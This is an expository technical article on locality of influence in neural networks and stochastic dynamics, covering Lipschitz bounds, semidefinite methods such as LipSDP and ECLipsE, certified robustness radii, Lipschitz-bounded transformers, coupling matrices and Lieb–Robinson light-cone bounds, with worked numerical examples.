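# Locality of influence in neural networks and stochastic dynamics: how far a change in one input spreads across layers and time-steps

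## What it means for influence to be local

Many systems compute or evolve in steps, and in each step every component depends directly on only a few others. In a deep neural network, each step is a layer, and the components are units, or the pixels, graph nodes or words that the network processes. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same update to a stored state, so each step is a time-step. A system of random variables can work the same way, with each time-step redrawing the variables from probabilities that depend on their neighbours' current values.

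The *influence* of one component on another is how much a change in the first changes the second after a given number of steps. In a random system, it is how much the second component's probability distribution changes. Influence is local when it is zero or small between components that are far apart. Influence may not stay local even if components interact directly only with their neighbours, because those neighbours can pass a change on to their own neighbours, and after enough steps it may reach every component.

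How far influence spreads matters in practice for learned systems, because their behaviour comes from training and is not specified in advance. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, start from the fact that a small perturbation of an image can greatly change a network's output. A bound on influence can rule out such changes. For example, if changing one pixel can shift the gap between a classifier's two leading scores by at most 0.1, and the gap is 0.3, then no change to that pixel alone can alter the answer. A bound can also guarantee stability. If every disturbance to a recurrent controller fades within fifty time-steps, a brief sensor fault cannot disrupt it permanently.

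### Finite changes and derivatives

Let x_i(t) be the state of component i after t steps. One measure of component j's influence on component i is the *finite change*, the difference in x_i(t) between two runs whose starting states differ only in component j. The other is the *Jacobian block*, the derivative of x_i(t) with respect to x_j(0). The block is a number if each component is a number, and a matrix if each component is a vector, such as the representation of a word in a language model. The blocks for all pairs i and j make up the Jacobian, the full matrix of derivatives.

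Much of the literature measures influence with derivatives, which are easy to compute. But a derivative is undefined for an input that cannot change by a tiny amount, such as the choice of a word. *Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026), a study of how far information travels in networks that operate on graphs, therefore uses the gradient for continuous inputs and replaces a discrete input with another permitted value.

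For a smooth system, the finite change equals the size of the initial change times the average derivative along the straight path between the two starting values. A bound on the Jacobian block at every point on the path therefore also bounds the finite change, but the block's value at a single point does not. For example, many networks use the function tanh to map a number into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope at 3 is about 0.01. Based on that slope, a move from 3 to −3 should shift the output by about 0.06, but the actual shift is 1.99.

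### Norms and Lipschitz constants

A change usually affects many components at once, and a *norm* measures its size with one number. If each of 100 units moves by 0.01, the maximum norm of the change is 0.01, the Euclidean norm is 0.1, and the sum of absolute values is 1. Which norm to use depends on whether the largest change in any one unit matters or the total change does.

The *Lipschitz constant* of a map f is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. Formally, it is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For tanh it is 1, its steepest slope. For a map on many components, the constant depends on the norm. For example, a map that copies one unit into 100 others has Lipschitz constant 1 in the maximum norm, 10 in the Euclidean norm and 100 in the sum norm.

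This definition covers all inputs, including ones that never occur. Avant and Morgansen also define a local version, which compares one nominal input with a limited set of alternatives. For example, the rectifier, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its global constant is 1. If the nominal input is −1 and no permitted input exceeds 0.5, the output rises by at most 0.5 when the input rises by 1.5, so the local constant is only 1/3. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the constant for the whole network, but this bound is often very loose.

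### Kinks and jumps

A function with a finite Lipschitz constant may have kinks, as the ReLU has at zero. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) connects the constant to the derivative through Rademacher's theorem, which guarantees that such a function still has a derivative almost everywhere. The largest norm of that derivative is the Lipschitz constant. *ExLipBaB* (2026), which presents a method for computing the constant exactly, handles the kink itself with a generalized Jacobian, the set of all weighted averages of the derivatives that occur arbitrarily close by. For the ReLU at zero, this set contains every number from 0 to 1. A kink can make the derivative at a single point a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. At −1 the ReLU's derivative is 0, yet moving the input from −1 to 3 raises the output by 3.

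Jumps in the output are worse, and large language models now contain them. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer has many small subnetworks, called experts. It scores them for each input and runs only the k with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this divides the input space into regions. Within a region, the chosen experts stay the same and the map is smooth. On a boundary, two experts tie for the last of the k places, and crossing it swaps one for the other, so the output jumps. For example, suppose one expert always outputs 0, another always outputs 10, and the sign of the input determines which one runs. The derivative is zero wherever it exists, but an arbitrarily small change across the boundary moves the output by 10, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant.

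Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input drifting at random will eventually hit a boundary with probability one, even though the boundaries have zero volume. How often a small disturbance switches experts depends on the scoring rule. *L2R* (2026) reports the effect of adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to the inputs to the scoring. The top expert stayed the same in 97.4% of cases with an ordinary linear rule, and in 67.3% with a variant that compressed the inputs first and left the scores unbounded. These figures don't measure how much each switch changed the result, which may be little when the two experts have similar outputs.

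In a system that runs for many steps and whose update rule has jumps, a finite change can spread even though infinitesimal changes die out. *Stable chaos* (Politi and Torcini, 2009) reviews chains of units in which each unit applies a simple rule with a jump and mixes with its two neighbours. Infinitesimal changes in these chains shrink exponentially, but for some coupling strengths a finite change in a few units spreads along the chain at a steady speed. The chain eventually settles into a repeating pattern, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the chain's length, and with 100 units it is already too long to observe in practice.

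Finite changes can grow faster than infinitesimal ones even without a true jump. Cencini and Torcini's *Linear and nonlinear information flow in spatially extended systems* shows this by replacing the jump with a continuous segment 0.002 wide with a slope of −465. This rule has a Lipschitz constant of 465, but a bound based on that constant, though valid, is almost uninformative.

### The coupling graph and structural reach

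The *coupling graph* has an edge from j to i wherever component j acts directly on component i in a single step. For example, suppose three units have the updates x_1 → tanh(x_1), x_2 → tanh(x_1 + x_2) and x_3 → tanh(x_2). The graph then has edges from 1 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 2 and 2 to 3. A change in unit 1 therefore takes at least two steps to reach unit 3, and a change in unit 3 has no effect on the later values of any unit, including its own.

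The *structural reach* of an output is the set of inputs that have a path to it in this graph within the available steps. Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, computes it recursively for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Before the first layer, each position in the text depends only on itself. At each layer, a position also comes to depend on everything that the positions it reads already depend on. If each position reads itself and the 127 before it at every layer, its structural reach after twenty layers extends 20 × 127 = 2,540 positions back. Training may leave some of these paths unused, but it cannot add new ones.

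Experiments confirm that influence can stop at a hard boundary. Yang trained a transformer whose layers all read within the same fixed blocks of text. When the answer was in a different block from the question, the model picked the right one of four candidates exactly 25% of the time, which is chance. Bianchi trained graph networks to copy one of five possible labels from one marked node to another. In one design, Stable-ChebNet, information can travel at most 20 edges. Its accuracy was 95% at distance 20 but fell to chance, 20%, at distance 21.

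An input within reach does not always influence the output. Four other designs in the same experiment also had a reach of 20 and had learned the task perfectly at distances from 2 to 10, but they scored at about chance at distance 15. Where accuracy fell, changing the source label no longer reliably changed the prediction, so the drop in accuracy reflected a loss of influence. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) found similar variation among five language models that kept only the internal states of the latest 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had to recall a code word whose own state had just been dropped, though later states might still carry it. Their accuracy ranged from 32% to 100%, with chance at 25%.

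This calls for a second notion, *effective reach*, which is the distance beyond which influence, whether measured or bounded, falls below a stated threshold. Effective reach can be much shorter than structural reach. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied image networks in which each unit combines a small patch of the layer below. In a linear network with equal weights and patches three pixels wide, 24 layers give a structural reach of 24 pixels on either side. The influence, however, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 4 pixels, because far more paths lead to the output from the centre than from the edge.

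### Size, spread and duration

Asking whether a change dies out combines three questions: how large the change becomes in total, how far it spreads across components, and how long it lasts. In a set of isolated units that each double their value at every step, a change grows without limit but never spreads to other units. If each unit instead keeps its value, a change stays the same size and in the same place forever. Cencini and Torcini accordingly describe their chains by two separate numbers, the rate at which small changes grow and the velocity at which they advance.

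The shift register shows clearly why the questions should be kept apart. It is a row of units in which each copies its left neighbour: x_i(t+1) = x_(i−1)(t). The wiring is very sparse, with one incoming edge per unit. If unit 0 changes by 1, the change moves to unit 1 after one step and reaches unit n after n steps, still at size 1. The Jacobian block from unit 0 to unit n after n steps is therefore exactly 1, however large n is. Each unit holds the change for only one step, and the total change stays constant until it passes the end of the row.

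Sparse wiring limits how fast influence travels but doesn't make it fade. Fading depends on the strength of the links. With the same coupling graph, if each unit passes on 0.9 of the change it receives, the change after n steps is 0.9^n of its original size, which is below 0.01 by step 44.

Some tasks need influence to travel without fading, because if influence is guaranteed to fade, the system will forget its inputs. *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) describes a recurrent network that stores its recent inputs as waves moving across its units. On synthetic memory tasks, it learned faster than comparable networks without waves and ended with much lower error.

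### A line of units

A slightly richer system will serve as a running example. Units sit on a line, and each one combines its own value with those of its two neighbours:

x_i(t+1) = tanh(a x_i(t) + b x_(i−1)(t) + b x_(i+1)(t)), with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2.

If all units start at zero, they stay at zero. Suppose instead that unit 0 starts at 1 and the others start at zero. After one step, unit 0 is tanh(0.4) = 0.380 and each neighbour is tanh(0.2) = 0.197. After the second step, unit 0 is tanh(0.4 × 0.380 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.197) = tanh(0.231) = 0.227, and unit 1 is tanh(0.4 × 0.197 + 0.2 × 0.380) = tanh(0.155) = 0.154. The change also reaches unit 2 for the first time in this step, making it tanh(0.2 × 0.197) = 0.039. The table continues to the third step. The numbers in parentheses are the Jacobian blocks at the zero state, which equal the effects the derivative predicts for a change of size 1.

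| Distance from unit 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 (0.400) | 0.227 (0.240) | 0.151 (0.160) |
| 1, each side | 0.197 (0.200) | 0.154 (0.160) | 0.114 (0.120) |
| 2, each side | 0 (0) | 0.039 (0.040) | 0.046 (0.048) |
| 3, each side | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.0079 (0.0080) |
| Sum over all units | 0.775 (0.800) | 0.613 (0.640) | 0.488 (0.512) |

The total change shrinks by at least a fifth in each step, because a + 2b = 0.8 and tanh never increases a difference. The change also spreads one unit farther in each step. At distance 2 it is still rising at step 3 while the total falls, so a single distant unit is a poor guide to whether a disturbance is dying out. The sum of the derivatives is 0.8^t, which drops below 0.01 at step 21.

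After three steps the structural reach is 3. The effective reach is 2 with a threshold of 0.01 and 3 with a threshold of 0.001, so an effective reach is meaningful only when its threshold is given. Some measures avoid a threshold by using shares of the total influence. Bianchi reports the smallest radius that holds 90% of the influence on an output, which is 2 here. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) averages distance weighted by influence, which gives 0.94. Both figures depend only on how influence is distributed over distance, so they would stay the same if every influence in the table were a million times smaller.

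The slope of tanh is largest at zero, so the derivatives in the table are also upper bounds for every other starting state. The coupling matrix contains such a bound for each direct link, and one can use it to bound influence without running the system. These bounds need not shrink, however. If b is raised from 0.2 to 0.4, the coupling graph stays the same, but a + 2b becomes 1.2, and a small change near zero grows by a fifth in each step until the flattening of tanh limits the growth.

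## Lipschitz constants and the total amplification of a change

The total change in the line of units shrinks by at least a fifth per step because every step has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8. The same reasoning covers networks whose layers all differ. Suppose a layer g has Lipschitz constant L_g and the next layer f has constant L_f. Two inputs x and y leave g at most L_g‖x − y‖ apart, and f stretches that distance by at most L_f:

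‖f(g(x)) − f(g(y))‖ ≤ L_f ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L_f L_g ‖x − y‖.

Repeating the step for each further layer shows that the Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. This is the *product bound*. If each of fifty layers has constant 0.9, the bound is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so a change in the input shrinks to at most about 0.5% of its original size by the output. If each has constant 1.1, the bound is about 117, but because this is only an upper limit, the network may still shrink every change it receives.

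An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function, such as tanh or the ReLU, to each unit. Adding the constant vector doesn't change the distance between two points, and tanh and the ReLU both have Lipschitz constant 1. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most that of the matrix, which in the Euclidean norm is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The product bound thus takes little computation even for large networks. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so if the update has Lipschitz constant L, the bound after t steps is L^t.

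### Residual layers

Most deep networks now use residual layers, which add their input x to a computed result f(x). The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, and passing x through unchanged has constant 1, so the layer's bound is 1 + Lip(f). This is never below 1, so the product bound cannot prove that a change decays, however many residual layers a network has.

The bound can be exact. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) gives the example f(x) = x, where every layer x + f(x) doubles its input. But if f(x) = −0.5x, every layer halves its input, while the bound per layer is 1.5. After fifty layers, the product bound is about 600 million and the true factor is about 10^−15. The decay occurs because f(x) points in the opposite direction to x, and the Lipschitz constant of f doesn't measure direction.

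One remedy, used by Newhouse and colleagues, is a layer form that Large and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which each of N layers outputs a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant L, the layer's bound is 1 + (L − 1)/N, and the bound for all N layers is at most e^(L−1), however large N is. With L = 3 that is 7.4, compared with 4^N for ordinary residual layers. Bounds for the averaged form still cannot establish strong decay, because even when f is zero, a deep stack of these layers keeps about 37% of the change.

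### Why the product is too large

If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has spectral norm 2. The product bound for the pair is therefore 4, but every change comes out at its original size. For 25 such pairs in a row, the bound is about 10^15 and the true constant is still 1. The bound is exact only if a single change arrives at every layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most. In layers with hundreds of units, the directions rarely line up this well.

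The activation functions are a second reason the product bound can be loose. Consider the two-layer network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|. Its first weight matrix has entries 1 and −1, its second has entries 1 and 1, and both have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because |x| never changes by more than x does. If the two units have slopes s and t, the output changes s − t times as fast as the input. The slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so s − t cannot exceed 1 in size. The product bound is larger because it holds for any slopes between −1 and 1, including s = 1 and t = −1, which would give a factor of 2.

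One way to use this fact with little computation is to split each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For the ReLU, the split is z/2 + |z|/2. In the example, the two linear parts cancel. The remainders have slopes of ±1/2, which halves the product bound from 2 to 1, the correct value. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, extend this split to many layers and let it differ from unit to unit. They prove that taking half of each unit's largest slope as the linear part never gives a worse bound than the product.

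The gain over the product bound can be small. Sharifi and Fazlyab work through a network with weight matrices [1 2; 1 2] and [1 1; 1 2], where one hidden unit has slopes from 0.2 to 0.8 and the other from 0.6 to 0.7. The product bound is 6.22, the half-slope split gives 6.09 and the best split gives 5.96. Splitting halfway between each unit's smallest and largest slope gives 6.56, which is worse than the product bound. For any slopes in these ranges, the network stretches a change by at most a factor of 5.95, so the product bound is less than 5% too large. The first matrix has two identical rows, so its output changes almost along a single line, and that line is close to the direction the second matrix stretches most.

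### Semidefinite bounds

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on all large networks, so most researchers look for better upper bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, an influential method for computing such bounds, in 2019. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) restates and builds on it.

LipSDP turns the limits on each unit's slope into an inequality. If the slope is between 0 and 1 and the unit's input changes by v, its output changes by some h between 0 and v, so h(v − h) ≥ 0. The method then chooses a nonnegative weight for each inequality so that the weighted sum proves a bound on the change in the network's output.

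The network for |x| shows how. Let the input change by u, the first ReLU's output by g and the second's by h. The slope limits give g(u − g) ≥ 0 and h(−u − h) ≥ 0. With a weight of 2 on each,

u² − (g + h)² = 2g(u − g) + 2h(−u − h) + (u − g + h)².

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so the change in the output, g + h, is at most u. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1.

For a real network, a computer has to find the weights on the inequalities. The expression that remains after subtracting the weighted inequalities, a single square in the example above, must be nonnegative for every set of changes. This is equivalent to a certain symmetric matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Minimising the bound under this requirement is a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist.

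The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so computation time grows quickly with depth. On random ReLU networks with 60 units per layer, Xu and Sivaranjani measured 4 seconds for five layers and 417 seconds for 25. Using one weight per layer instead of one per unit cut the 25-layer time to 186 seconds, but the bound rose from 7.9 to 30.6.

### Solving one layer at a time

Each layer acts directly only on the next, so the rows for one layer in LipSDP's large matrix have nonzero entries only in the columns for that layer and its neighbours. One can therefore test the matrix layer by layer, eliminating the first layer, adding its effect to the block for the second, and continuing to the output. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that this sequence of small tests is equivalent to the single large one. A "messenger matrix" passed from each layer to the next summarises all the layers before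 it.

The tests are equivalent for any given weights, but they can lead to different choices of weights. The algorithm fixes the weights for one layer before it moves on, looking ahead only to the next weight matrix, so a choice that suits the next layer may be poor for the tenth. Working layer by layer keeps the number of small optimisation problems proportional to depth. The fastest version uses one weight per layer and computes it from a formula, without optimisation.

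### Bounds that hold near one input

Restricting any of these bounds to fewer inputs can lower it further. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an early method for doing this. For all inputs within a given distance of one example, it computes a range for the value entering each ReLU. If the whole range is negative, the unit outputs zero for all of these inputs and passes on no change, so one can delete its row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows or columns never raises a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced matrices' norms is at most the global product. In the network for |x|, the second ReLU is off for every input between 2 and 4. Without it, the remaining weights are 1 and 1, and the bound falls from 2 to 1.

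Huang and colleagues applied this during training. They also capped each ReLU at a learned upper limit, so that a unit could be constant at that limit as well as at zero. They rewarded networks for having more constant units, and this let them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local instead narrows the slope limits layer by layer. It runs the network on the central input and uses the messenger matrix to bound how strongly the input can affect each unit in the next layer. Multiplying that bound by the radius of the region gives an interval around the unit's central value. The algorithm then finds the activation's smallest and largest slopes in that interval. For example, a tanh unit whose input stays between 1 and 2 has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42, a much narrower range than 0 to 1. The algorithm uses these limits in the layer's small optimisation problem, then updates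 the messenger matrix with the solution.

The table gives Xu and Sivaranjani's results for a random ReLU network with 25 layers of 40 units. The local bounds hold for inputs within distance 1 of a single point.

| Method | Inputs covered | Bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | all | 24,404 | – |
| LipSDP, one weight per unit | all | 2.11 | 97.7 |
| LipSDP, one weight per layer | all | 9.57 | 58.7 |
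| ECLipsE (the earlier, global version) | all | 8.98 | 28.9 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | near one point | 1.32 | 44.1 |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, formula only | near one point | 62.4 | 0.3 |

LipSDP's bound is more than 10,000 times smaller than the product. The formula takes a third of a second to compute and gives a bound about 400 times smaller than the product. The 1.32 and the 2.11 are estimates of different quantities, since the 1.32 does not cover inputs farther away.

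On larger networks, the method that gives the smaller bound varies from network to network. LipSDP was too slow to run on a whole network, so Xu and Sivaranjani split each network into blocks of ten layers and multiplied the blocks' constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. For 60 layers of 100 units, the split LipSDP gave a bound of 5,743 in 16 minutes on three processors, and the most accurate local version gave 6,496 in 18 minutes on one. For 40 layers of 100 units, the split LipSDP gave 443 and the local version gave 0.00005, which means that this network's output is almost constant across the region.

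Shrinking the region shows how much of a bound is slack. In a network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product bound was 3 × 10^10. The most accurate local bound was 1.8 million at radius 5, about 85,000 at radius 1/5 and 0.009 at radius 1/25. At radius 1/3125 it was 0.00154, which matches the norm of the Jacobian at the central input. No valid bound can be lower than that norm, so almost no slack was left at this radius. The network's activations are piecewise linear, with a single kink at zero. Once a unit's interval no longer contains the kink, its slope is known exactly, which helps explain the sudden drop. The formula-only version widens the slope limits again to make its formula work, and its bound was still about 600,000 at the smallest radius.

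### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

Let m be a classifier's *margin* on some input, the gap between its two leading scores, and let L be a Lipschitz bound in the Euclidean norm. Moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most Lr. The gap between two scores changes most when one falls by Lr/√2 and the other rises by the same amount, which closes it by √2Lr. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

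r < m / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*, which Xu and Sivaranjani credit to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). The √2 would be 2 if both scores could move by the full Lr, but they cannot, because the total length of the change is at most Lr.

If L holds only within distance ε of the input, the certified radius cannot exceed ε. Xu and Sivaranjani try several values of ε and keep the largest certified radius. For one image of a handwritten digit, with a margin of about 0.97, the product bound of 236 certifies a radius of 0.003. A local bound of 60, valid to distance 1/2, certifies 0.011. A local bound of 35, valid only to distance 1/64, would give 0.020 by the formula, but the radius is capped at 1/64, or 0.016. Over twenty images, local bounds raised the average certified radius from 0.0020 to 0.0122, a factor of 6.14.

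Even the larger figure, 0.0122, is small, equivalent to changing one pixel by about three of its 255 grey levels when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Xu and Sivaranjani attacked the same network by using gradients to search for harmful changes up to size 0.5, and recorded failures on only 4.25% of test images. For most images, the search found no harmful change even at forty times the average certified radius. The search could have missed harmful changes, so the true safe radius could lie anywhere between the certified radius and 0.5.

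A low L does not by itself mean a larger certified radius, because dividing every score by 10 divides both L and the margin by 10. Comparing networks by L therefore requires holding something else fixed, such as accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The one with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew larger.

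### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse and colleagues kept the bound low throughout the training of transformers, instead of measuring it on a finished network. Standard attention, which combines information from different words, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so they first rescaled it. They also used the averaged residual layers described above and removed the normalisation steps that usually keep training stable. After every training step, they limited the norms of the weight matrices. Their main experiments used Muon, a training algorithm whose updates have a bounded spectral norm. This bounds how much a matrix's norm can grow in one step, so the strength of the correction needed to keep it under the limit can be calculated in advance.

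Computing the bound takes two passes through the network. The first pass bounds the size of the internal values, because attention becomes more sensitive as its inputs grow. The second pass applies the rules for sums and compositions. The norm is the largest root-mean-square change in any one word's representation.

On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character with 60% accuracy. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model that may not have been carefully tuned. Internet text was much harder to fit under a low bound. The table shows four models with 145 million parameters each.

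| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy on the next token | Training tokens | Largest internal value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |
| none (standard baseline) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |

The bound of 10^264 is useless as a certificate, because even with a comfortable margin between the top two scores, it would guarantee the answer only against changes far too small for a computer to represent in an ordinary input. The bound also doesn't estimate how sensitive the model is, because it assumes that the worst case at each of the network's 24 residual connections feeds into the worst case at the next. It corresponds to a factor of about 10^11 at each connection.

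The last column of the table suggests that amplification on this scale does not occur on real text. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, no internal value in the 10^264 model exceeded 160, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. This evidence is indirect, though, because a function can stay between −160 and 160 and still be extremely steep in places. Jacobian norms at real inputs would give a lower limit on the true constant, as they did for the 30-layer network above, and would show how loose the 10^264 bound is.

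These results also don't show that an accurate language model has to be sensitive, because the training limited the bound, which is stricter than limiting the true constant. The pair of layers that double and halve opposite coordinates leaves every change at its original size, but would not be allowed if the product of the layers' constants had to be at most 1. Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of training image classifiers against a loose bound, which restricts the network more than robustness requires and lowers accuracy. The low score at a bound of 10 may therefore be due as much to the bounding method as to the task.

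### How much, but not where

Even an exact Lipschitz constant doesn't measure where a change goes. The constant is 1 both for a row of units that each keep their value and for the shift register, which carries a change to the far end of the row.

In the line of units, the Lipschitz constant of 0.8 implies that a change of size 1 has an effect of at most 0.8³ = 0.512 on any unit after three steps, regardless of distance. The actual effect is 0.0079 at distance 3 and zero at distance 4.

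Bounding the effect of one input on one output at a time recovers some of this detail. Xu and Sivaranjani's method can do this for any chosen inputs and outputs by keeping only the matching columns of the first weight matrix and rows of the last. But a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million input-output pairs, and each needs its own bound.

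## Coupling matrices and the speed at which a change spreads

A *coupling matrix* replaces the single Lipschitz constant with one number per direct link, and its powers bound the influence between every pair of components. Let component i have the update x_i(t+1) = F_i(x(t)). The entry A_ij is the Lipschitz constant of F_i with respect to x_j alone, so changing only x_j by δ changes F_i by at most A_ij|δ|, whatever values the other components have. The entry is zero if the coupling graph has no edge from j to i. In the line of units, A has a on its diagonal, b immediately on either side of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because tanh never increases a difference.

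To compare two states x and y that differ in many components, turn x into y one component at a time. Replacing x_j with y_j moves F_i by at most A_ij|x_j − y_j|, so all the replacements together move it by at most the sum:

|F_i(x) − F_i(y)| ≤ Σ_j A_ij |x_j − y_j|.

Now run the system from two starting states, and let u(t) be the list of absolute differences between the runs after t steps, with one entry per component. The inequality becomes u(t+1) ≤ A u(t), entry by entry. Because A has no negative entries, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality, so u(2) ≤ A u(1) ≤ A² u(0), and in general

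u(t) ≤ A^t u(0).

If two runs differ at the start only in component j, then after t steps they differ in component i by at most (A^t)_ij times the initial difference, where A is the coupling matrix. In a network whose layers differ, the product of the layers' matrices replaces A^t. Bounds for graph networks similarly involve powers of an adjacency matrix. For random systems, the coupling matrix is the Dobrushin matrix, whose entries bound changes in probability.

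### Influence as a sum over paths

Writing out the matrix product gives

(A^t)_ij = Σ A_(i,k_(t−1)) ⋯ A_(k_2,k_1) A_(k_1,j),

where the sum runs over all choices of the intermediate components k_1 to k_(t−1). Each term is a path of t steps from j to i, with a weight equal to the product of the strengths of its links. In the line with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, a change can reach distance 2 in three steps by moving outward twice and staying put once. The pause can come first, second or third, so there are three paths, each of weight 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. Their sum, 0.048, is the Jacobian block computed earlier for that distance and time.

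If components act only on their immediate neighbours, (A^t)_ij is exactly zero when i and j are more than t units apart, which matches the structural reach. A change therefore spreads at most one unit per step, however strong the links are.

### Weighting paths by distance

The hard limit takes no account of how much weight the paths carry. A sharper bound comes from multiplying each link by a factor that grows with its length. Let d(i, j) be the distance between components i and j, pick a number μ > 0, and suppose that every row of A satisfies

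Σ_j A_ij e^(μ d(i,j)) ≤ α.

A path from j to i is at least as long as the direct distance d(i, j), so the product of the factors along its links is at least e^(μ d(i,j)). Multiplying (A^t)_ij by e^(μ d(i,j)) therefore gives at most the weighted sum over all paths from j to i. Summing over every path of t steps that ends at i gives at most α^t, because each step contributes at most one factor of α. Hence

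(A^t)_ij ≤ α^t e^(−μ d(i,j)).

With v = ln(α)/μ, the right-hand side equals e^(−μ(d(i,j) − vt)). The bound is 1 at distance vt and falls by a factor of e for every further 1/μ of distance, so 1/μ is its decay length. The region within distance vt is called a *light cone*, after the region that light from an event can reach. Unlike in relativity, a small amount of influence usually extends outside the cone.

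The inequality holds for every μ whose row sums are finite, so we can choose the μ that gives the lowest speed. In the line with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the row sum is 0.4 + 0.4 cosh(μ), which is about 0.973 at μ = 0.9. The influence at distance d after t steps is therefore at most 0.973^t e^(−0.9d). This bound shrinks in both time and distance, so no outward cone is needed.

### A line that amplifies changes

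Raising a to 0.8 while keeping b at 0.2 makes the line unstable near zero. Its row sums are 1.2, so the total change may grow to 1.2^t times its initial size. With distance weights, the row sum is 0.8 + 0.4 cosh(μ), which gives the following speeds.

| μ | Weighted row sum α | Speed ln(α)/μ | Decay length 1/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.202 | 1.84 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.251 | 0.448 | 2 |
| 1.05 | 1.442 | 0.348 | 0.95 |
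| 2 | 2.305 | 0.418 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 30.5 | 0.683 | 0.2 |

A small μ gives a speed above the hard limit of 1, which is useless, and a very large μ brings the speed back up towards 1. The best μ is about 1.05, which gives a speed of 0.348 units per step.

After 100 steps, the bound on the total change is 1.2^100, or about 80 million times its initial size. At distance 50, the table's μ = 1.05 row gives a bound of 1.2 × 10^−7. Tuning μ to this distance and time lowers the bound to 3 × 10^−9, and the exact entry of A^100 is about 2 × 10^−10. A system can thus be highly unstable and still local. It can also be stable without being local. If each unit's next value is half the average of all the others, changes die out, but each one reaches every other unit in a single step.

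The speed of 0.348 units per step is also the actual long-run speed for this line. A small positive disturbance at unit 0 grows until the flattening of tanh stops it near 0.66, and the edge of the disturbed region moves outward at that speed.

### The Lieb–Robinson bound

The idea of a light cone in a system without relativity comes from quantum physics. Lieb and Robinson (1972), in *The finite group velocity of quantum spin systems*, studied lattices of small quantum magnets in which each magnet acts only on others within a fixed range. They measured influence with the commutator PQ − QP, where Q is an observable at one place at the start and P is an observable at another place at a later time. The commutator is zero if acting on Q's location at the start cannot affect what an observer later measures at P's location. They proved that it decays exponentially along any path through space and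 time that is faster than some finite speed. According to Cheneau's *Experimental tests of Lieb–Robinson bounds*, the result remained little known for more than thirty years, until quantum information theory and new experimental platforms drew wide attention to it.

A short modern proof, which Prémont-Schwarz and Hnybida (2010), in *Lieb-Robinson bounds with dependence on interaction strengths*, set out, closely follows the path argument above. An influence travels along chains of interactions, each overlapping the next. Suppose that every interaction has strength at most K, spans a distance of at most R and overlaps at most l others. Chains of n interactions then contribute at most (2Klt)^n/n! by time t, where the n! appears because the interactions have to act in order. A chain with nR < d cannot cover distance d, so multiplying each contribution by e^(μ(nR−d)) never lowers the total from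 the chains that do. Summing over n gives

exp(2Kl e^(μR) t − μd),

a light cone with speed 2Kl e^(μR)/μ. The lowest speed, 2eKlR, comes from μ = 1/R.

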